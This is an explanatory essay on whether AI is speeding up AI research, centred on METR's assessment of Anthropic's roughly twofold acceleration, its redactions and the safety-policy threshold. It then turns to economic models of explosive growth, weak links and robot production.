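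One reply is that researchers waste a lot of compute. AI workers could write experiments with fewer bugs, run them at a smaller scale, and choose them more carefully. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of their compute they would make progress 40% more slowly, so most experiments may add little. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a similar slowdown of 50%. But these researchers were imagining a tenfold cut, and a company with 900 times as much labour would face a far larger cut in compute per unit of labour. Beyond some point, only essential experiments would be left to cut.

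More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. This helps least with tests at the scale of the largest models. Davidson and Houlden reply that the number of such tests never grew anyway, because companies used their growing compute to train larger models.

A harder objection to answer is that past algorithms depended on scale. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, and if new methods behave the same way, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could discover excellent algorithms that they cannot use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be partly due to companies choosing to look for methods that work at large scale, which made sense because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers who knew that their compute would stay the same might look for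 different methods, but the historical data cannot show whether they would succeed.

### Work that AI cannot yet do

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole 3.6 times as fast. The other 20% takes as long as before and now accounts for most of the time.

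| Share of work sped up | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a company has already automated half its research, a better AI adds little unless it can do some of the other half. METR's November tests suggest that AI is still bad at the parts of research that require judgement, such as deciding what makes a useful evaluation.

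The law also implies that the last steps of automation matter most. If AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, raising that share from 50% to 80% adds about three to the overall speed-up multiple, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds more than 30. Research could therefore seem resistant to AI for years and then speed up sharply once models can do the remaining tasks, even without a sudden jump in their abilities.

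Amdahl's law also assumes that a job always consists of the same tasks in the same proportions, but researchers can change the mix. If programming takes almost no time, it may be better to run quick tests of ten ideas than to spend a week deciding which one is best. This makes the overall speedup larger than the law's figure, as long as the extra tests don't use up scarce compute.

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the software itself. If training has two stages that cost the same and AI can improve only one, then even reducing that stage's cost to zero would only double the efficiency of the whole process. Some components also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. AI could produce a burst of progress in the parts that are easiest to test, but the burst would end once the other parts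 made up most of the cost.

Such a burst could also improve some abilities more than others. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at finding better algorithms, which it could do without getting better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics and programming would probably speed up, while progress in messier fields would depend on data that AI could not easily generate. They add that a narrow system might discover a way to learn quickly from few examples, which could then spread the gains to other fields. Without such a breakthrough, even a strong feedback loop might not produce AI that matches experts in most professions.

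### The length of a training run

Many improvements help AI research only after a company has trained, tested and deployed a new model. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast feedback can amplify a gain, even if the company does unlimited research in the meantime. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a gain can grow at most 1.5-fold in each development cycle, which is 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles and about fivefold a year with three-month cycles. Only eight six-month cycles fit into the 49 months to the end of 2030.

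Companies can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner instead of training a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which the length of a training run has to halve every time the pace of progress doubles. In that version, software must double six times before the pace doubles, up from about five, but the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed.

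Some improvements also need no new training run, such as better tools for an existing model. But the simulation lets training runs get shorter without limit, and somebody still has to check whether the new model is better and safe to deploy. Burtsev counts all of that in the cycle, including human review, so a company that required a month of safety tests would limit the feedback even if training were instant.

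### Labour uplift and research acceleration

Labour uplift is how many times more work a researcher does with AI than without it. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than before, and it is usually smaller than labour uplift. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An eightfold increase in code could correspond to a much smaller increase in the pace of AI progress.

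Suppose that researchers used to split their time equally between code and everything else, that the two kinds of work matter equally to the result, and that AI helps only with code. In a standard economic formula, total useful work is then the product of the square roots of the two outputs. Eight times as much code therefore gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much useful work.

Labour is still only one input to research, alongside compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, a 2.8-fold uplift in labour makes software progress 2.8^0.55, or 1.8, times as fast. Doubling the pace of software progress would take a 3.5-fold uplift. If half of AI progress comes from more compute instead of better software, as Davidson and Houlden assume for recent years, the 2.8-fold uplift makes overall progress only 1.4 times as fast.

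| Quantity | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8-fold |
| Labour uplift | 2.8-fold |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8-fold |
| Pace of AI progress overall | 1.4-fold |

The step from the amount of code to uplift is the least secure. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function. If it writes twice as many, useful code has grown only fourfold and the uplift is 2. Engineers also ask AI for charts, tests and small tools that they would not have written by hand, and most of these do little for research. However, the calculation leaves out any help from AI with reading, planning or analysing results, which would raise the uplift.

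If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who spent half their time on each could at most have doubled both, even with instant programming. The eightfold growth in code therefore suggests that either they have found ways to substitute extra code for other work, or much of the new code has little value. Counting lines doesn't show which explanation is right.

The difference between uplift and acceleration also affects the estimate of feedback at Anthropic. With labour weighted at 0.55, the fourfold uplift that staff reported would raise research effort only 2.1-fold. That would lower the estimate from 9% to about 5% per ECI point, a third of the 15% threshold.

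A constant uplift would speed up progress only temporarily. In the feedback equation, a one-time increase in research effort raises the growth rate immediately, but A then climbs faster, so ideas get harder to find sooner. If research effort then grows no faster than it did before, the growth rate gradually returns to its old level. If a company's staff reported the same threefold uplift every year, its progress would therefore gradually return towards the old pace. Only an uplift that kept rising could sustain the faster pace.

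## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said that the newest model made them about four times as productive, and by October their estimate had risen to about 12 times. If productivity gains of that size speed up research, the company's models should also have improved faster, including unreleased ones. METR looked for this in Anthropic's internal records between 12 August and 29 October, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

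### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied the company's data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents.

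Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

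Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It is hard to say which way this dependence would bias the result. METR found more acceleration than Anthropic had publicly admitted, which doesn't look like deference. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors might welcome the news that its progress had doubled.

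### A steeper line since October 2025

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. To put these on the same timeline as released models, METR dated them by the day most Anthropic employees got access. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

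The unreleased models matter because the public ones are also consistent with a single large jump, Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. Suppose capability normally rises by one unit a month and one exceptional model adds six units on top. After a year the total gain is 18 units, so progress looks 1.5 times as fast as before. After two years the gain is 30 units and the apparent speed-up has shrunk to 1.25 times, whereas a lasting doubling of the pace would still show up as 2 times.

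The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three more internal models between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. If Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, adding later models should have lowered the estimate. But one company trained all three models within about four months, so they probably share many of the same improvements and are not independent confirmations.

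| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's judgement from all the evidence | about 2 (1.3 or 3 not surprising) |

The main figure is less certain than its interval in the first row implies, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

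METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 in the third row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing its scores with theirs would understate its progress. For the first explanation to account for the whole gap, Anthropic's earlier pace must have been 36% higher than the main analysis found.

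METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, in an executive summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Part of the increase would then be Anthropic catching up with competitors. Epoch AI's index of public models showed no second acceleration up to the summer of 2026, and OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar metric. Applying the figure of 1.9 to the whole industry assumes that other companies have sped up as much as Anthropic, which their public scores do not show.

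The AECI also favours tasks whose results a program can check, so METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work. This is another reason why "twice as fast" may overstate AI progress in general. The figure may also be too low, because many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, which tends to hide progress by the best models, and METR saw signs that the AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Some growth rates had also risen further in the most recent data.

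### How much of the increase AI caused

METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

How much AI alone has sped up progress depends heavily on its share of the overall speedup. If the overall pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast.

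| Overall pace | Pace due to AI, if it caused half the increase | Pace due to AI, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

METR is confident that more computing power, the most obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute has grown, but it was also growing before October 2025, and only faster growth could explain a faster pace.

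The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding addresses only part of this explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the presenter Luisa Rodriguez replies that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This is a good argument against a single breakthrough, whose effect would fade, but a weaker one against hiring and spending, which can keep growing for years. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

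Spending and AI can overlap as explanations for faster research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents worked simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An economist could count the chips running those agents as higher spending, while METR could count the agents' work as a contribution from AI. Both would be right about the past, but they would differ about the future, because an acceleration that needs ever more money would weaken once Anthropic could no longer raise its spending so quickly.

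One researcher interviewed by METR said that writing the code for a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, and that with AI, staff now test many more ideas. The interviews suggest that most of the benefit comes from this kind of help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

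METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If so, this weakens the argument that a shortage of chips for experiments will soon stop AI researchers from being useful. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident that its latest view is final.

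### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

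ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

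McCandlish's argument is strongest for training methods that a competitor could copy. It is less convincing for summary figures, such as an estimate of how quickly algorithmic efficiency has grown, though a competitor could learn even from those which kind of research is most productive. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought the published report "is missing too much". Cotra, who finds the report alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version.

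Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Readers also cannot tell how much of METR's confidence comes from that evidence and how much from the AECI.

Outsiders can check part of the claim later, when Anthropic releases new models. If its internal models have improved twice as fast, its public models should eventually improve faster on independent tests too. Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's report, was about five months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. That fits METR's conclusion, but a lasting change of pace would have to show up in later models too.

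### Other signs of acceleration, from stronger to weaker

The AECI at least measures the quality of the models, which faster research is supposed to improve. Anthropic's other indicators measure how much work AI does or how much it seems to help, so inferring the pace of research from any of them requires a further assumption.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers mostly checkable tasks at one company |
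| Research work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Measures share of work, not speed |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times as much | Counts quantity, not value |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times in October | Opinions, from informal polls |
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | Over 80% | Fits almost any change in pace |

The R&D Automation Index is the most useful of these. Anthropic grades its research tasks from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

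Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The index is still compatible with a doubling, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It is better evidence of a rapid change in how Anthropic works than of any particular speed-up. Business Today adds that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI systems to grade AI's work carries its own risk.

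Code output is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks that the rise implies a large uplift. In a July note, Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, and every standard economic model he tried then gave a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him.

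Two of Anthropic's tests show large gains on particular programming tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made a piece of training code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least precisely specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Anthropic reported these figures itself, no one has audited them, and they cover only programming.

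Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI multiplies their output roughly tripled between spring and October. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. Estimates were about sixfold for Claude Mythos 5 and about twelvefold for the best internal model in October. The October figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

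METR has long doubted such surveys. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Participants reported that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Value may rise less than speed because some of the tasks people do with AI were not worth doing before AI sped them up.

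The assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's code allow a rough comparison between these surveys and METR's result. They are that labour has a weight of 0.55 in software research and that better software accounts for half of past AI progress.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | METR's survey, highest estimate of value | 1.2 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, with Mythos Preview | 1.6 |
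| 12 | Anthropic staff, October | 2.5 |

METR estimates that AI's part of the doubling was to make overall progress 1.8 times as fast. To do that, AI would need to multiply labour by about 5.7. That is less than half of what Anthropic's staff reported in October but far more than METR's survey found in spring. METR's conclusion could therefore be right even if the staff estimates are greatly exaggerated. But if AI had really only doubled labour at Anthropic, something else would have to explain most of the acceleration.

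The share of code written by AI is the weakest indicator because it doesn't show whether total output has grown. When Claude writes 80% of the code, output has grown fivefold if engineers still write as much by hand as they used to, but it hasn't grown at all if they write a fifth as much. Even total output wouldn't show how much of the code improved a model.

### The doubling in Anthropic's safety policy

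Whether progress has doubled matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its AI can do and has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

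In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic was more equivocal in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

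The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers the misleading impression that this level was still some way off. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's public verdict that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

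In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling due to AI. Mowshowitz recalls that its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Several differences help reconcile this with METR's result. METR's "about twice" includes every cause, and METR attributes a speed-up of about 1.8 times to AI. METR also compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, the same progress is a smaller multiple of it. By late October METR had also included newer models, which raised its estimate.

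The two results can therefore both be right, but only barely. If the overall pace were 2.25 instead of 2, which is well inside METR's range, and AI's share stayed at 80%, AI alone would account for a doubling. The policy as Cotra describes it requires that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, so AI's part alone may not need to reach 2.

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. In the filing for its share sale, from the same week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position under the policy. The date of that decision matters because Anthropic plans to have specific protections in place by the time it reaches the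 threshold, to make its models harder to steal and to monitor AI development inside the company.

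## How capable AI would change the economy and how long that takes

Faster AI research does not by itself change the rest of the economy, because firms have to use the results and much of the world's work is physical. World output has grown about 3% a year. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and "explosive growth" usually means 30% a year. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AI could ever cause growth that fast, and how soon.

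### Why growth could feed itself

Labour is the main input that money cannot multiply. A company can reinvest its profits in more machines, but a country cannot manufacture workers. Suppose output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L in this way:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

If investors double the amount of capital and the workforce stays the same, output rises only 32%, because there are too few people to use the extra machines. If AI systems and robots can do everything workers do, investment can increase labour too, and doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The larger output pays for twice as many machines and robots, so growth no longer slows. If AI also improves technology, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

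*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) found a similar feedback loop in history. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400, and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. New ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Output per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since then. AI could restore the loop by taking the place of the additional people.

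A simple curve that fits 10,000 years of output data reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson did not treat this as a forecast, partly because the data showing steady growth in recent times are much better. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the experts were given no information about advanced AI and were not asked about extreme outcomes, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could replace workers.

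### Growth when AI does only part of the work

In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, the economy can grow very fast without full automation. Investment in chips and research lets AI do a larger share of all tasks and lets companies run more "digital workers". Both raise output, part of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time.

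In the economic model used in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year under the default settings once AI can do 30% of tasks. Reaching 30% growth requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, modeled growth when AI could do 40% of tasks was still 12% a year, about the peak rate of East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

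The model's dates are much less credible. It put the optimal investment in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while the largest announced project was $500 billion. It also predicted 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. These figures are too high partly because the model lets software do physical work without robots, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The model also leaves out AI's effect on other technologies, which lowers its estimates. GATE is useful for exploring how partial automation could speed up growth, but not for predicting when that will happen.

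### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers do some tasks almost for free, but the tasks that remain scarce, which Jones calls weak links, limit what people can produce.

Suppose an economy needs two kinds of tasks in equal measure, and AI can do only one kind:

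output = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

Here x is the amount of work done on the tasks AI can do, and y is the amount done on the rest. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes x ten times as large, output rises to 1.8. If AI makes x unlimited, the first fraction falls to zero and output is 2, so unlimited work on half of all tasks only doubles the economy. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law.

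The result depends on how easily people can use more of the abundant tasks in place of the scarce ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 in the example. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a general formula for tasks that earn a share s of national income and then become free:

output multiple = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

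| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of income | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Half of everything, 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Nearly everything, 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 100 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, while GATE's default setting corresponds to about 0.61. Both values are below 1, so both models contain weak links. If all cognitive work became free over the next four years, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth with σ at 0.3, but about 17 points with σ at 0.61. Reaching 30% growth from this source alone would take a σ of about 0.7. With σ at 1 or above, making any one task unlimited would make total output unlimited.

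Nobody has measured σ for work that AI might take over. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, between their own value and GATE's. Firms can usually substitute one input for another more easily when they have years to redesign products and methods, so low values are more plausible for the four years to the end of 2030 than for the long run.

The table also assumes that people who used to do the automated tasks stop working. If they moved to the other half of the work and were equally good at it, y would double as well, and output in the first example would rise to 4. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a similar reply to the weak-links argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This holds even if tasks cannot replace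 one another at all. But it assumes that workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician, and retraining millions of people would take a large part of the time before 2031.

### Two simulations of the next decades

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation spreads over time and speeds up research. They ran the simulation once with machines improving as they have across American business since 1950, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

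| | Like past automation | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth in 2030 | just over 2% | just over 6% |
| Growth in 2040 | just over 2% | almost 10% |
| Later | 2.5% by 2075 | infinite income before 2060 |

Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every task, or if the share of tasks that needs people shrinks towards zero. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. Growth over the next few decades therefore depends mostly on the substitution elasticity, and later growth on whether there are tasks that machines can never do.

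Neither simulation comes close to explosive growth by 2030. The faster one reaches 6% that year, but it starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual American growth rate, so it assumes an acceleration that should already have happened. However, both simulations base the speed of automation on past rates. If AI learned to do most cognitive work within five years, automation would advance faster than it ever did in the computer industry. For this reason, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

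The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks industries had automated and when, and they call this a "heroic measurement". From ChatGPT's answers, they estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimate falls to 0.1 points. The dates in the simulations depend on this number, though the weak-links argument doesn't.

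### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Binder, a physicist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could copy itself if it needed no human workers. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, making a robot takes steel, motors and chips, and making steel takes ore and electricity. He combines the tables with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out to calculate the fastest growth the economy could sustain.

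People now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories. An automated economy could reinvest nearly everything. Robots would also be cheap compared with wages. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks.

The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds obstacles one at a time. Each row of this table includes the obstacles above it.

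| Assumption | Output doubles in, with today's working hours | Output doubles in, with plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 14 months | 10 months |
| They cost what Binder expects | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 16 months | 12 months |
| Equipment and buildings take time to become useful | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

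Even in the slowest case, the economy grows 26% a year without any new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves. But these rates apply to an economy that has already rebuilt itself around machinery, metals and construction. Binder expects that if AI able to do all human work existed today, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the two years after that.

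Much of this delay comes from automated sectors starting small. Suppose one starts at 1% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows 3% a year.

| Year | Automated share at the end | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 22% | 15% |
| 6 | 35% | 24% |
| 7 | 51% | 37% |

Growth passes 30% only in the seventh year, though it would do so in the third if the automated sector started at 10% of output. Explosive growth before 2031 would therefore require an automated sector that is already large by about 2028 or that grows much faster than Binder calculates.

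Binder measures physical output, which can grow much faster than economic statistics show. When machines produce more of something, its price usually falls, and statisticians then give it less weight. Output of manufactured goods could double every year while services that people still provide held back growth in measured output, as the weak-links argument implies. Binder and Jones could both be right, but a country with a thousand times as many factories would have changed enormously whatever its national accounts showed.

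Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on a forum wrote in the introduction that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The calculation assumes AI that can do all human work, and Binder says such AI is not close. It also assumes that owners reinvest and that governments let them.

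### Robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. However, most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is weak evidence of future demand from employers. Production of ordinary robotic arms has been doubling only every eight years.

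Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand becomes almost unlimited. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. Robots also need precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If all the reducers made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Allowing for both limits, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

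Ten million robots working around the clock would supply as many hours as about 44 million full-time employees, roughly 1% of the world's workforce. They would form a huge new industry but would not multiply world output. The estimate is for an expansion run by ordinary managers and engineers. Very capable AI might find better designs or factory plans, and robots could help build more robots, but these effects would matter more after 2030 because both depend on the first large wave of factories and robots.

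Before robots replace manual workers, AI could raise physical output by directing people. Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* that this could increase output about tenfold within a few years. In their breakdown, workers become twice as productive, firms are run about three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work, which together would multiply output by 12. They are uncertain about each factor, and the largest, better-run firms, is the least tangible. Firms would have to accept instructions from AI on how to organise themselves, and a better-run factory would still need more materials and power to produce more.

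Working machines have often spread slowly, even without an obvious technical obstacle. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes a robot company whose product worked but still wasn't everywhere six years later. He suspects that repairs, maintenance and low profits held it back. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but he expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless.

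### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI as a whole to spread in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish three stages: inventing new methods, developing products, and people and firms deciding to use them. Later slides by Narayanan give an example of each stage.

| Stage | Example |
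|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models |
| Products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Software made to suit each person |

The stages run at different speeds. A laboratory can release a new model every few months, but a hospital that uses it may have to change its records, staffing, insurance and rules about who is responsible for mistakes. According to an account of the framework published by O'Reilly, even product development is at an early stage. Users expect software to work the same way every time, and developers are still learning how to build dependable products from unreliable language models.

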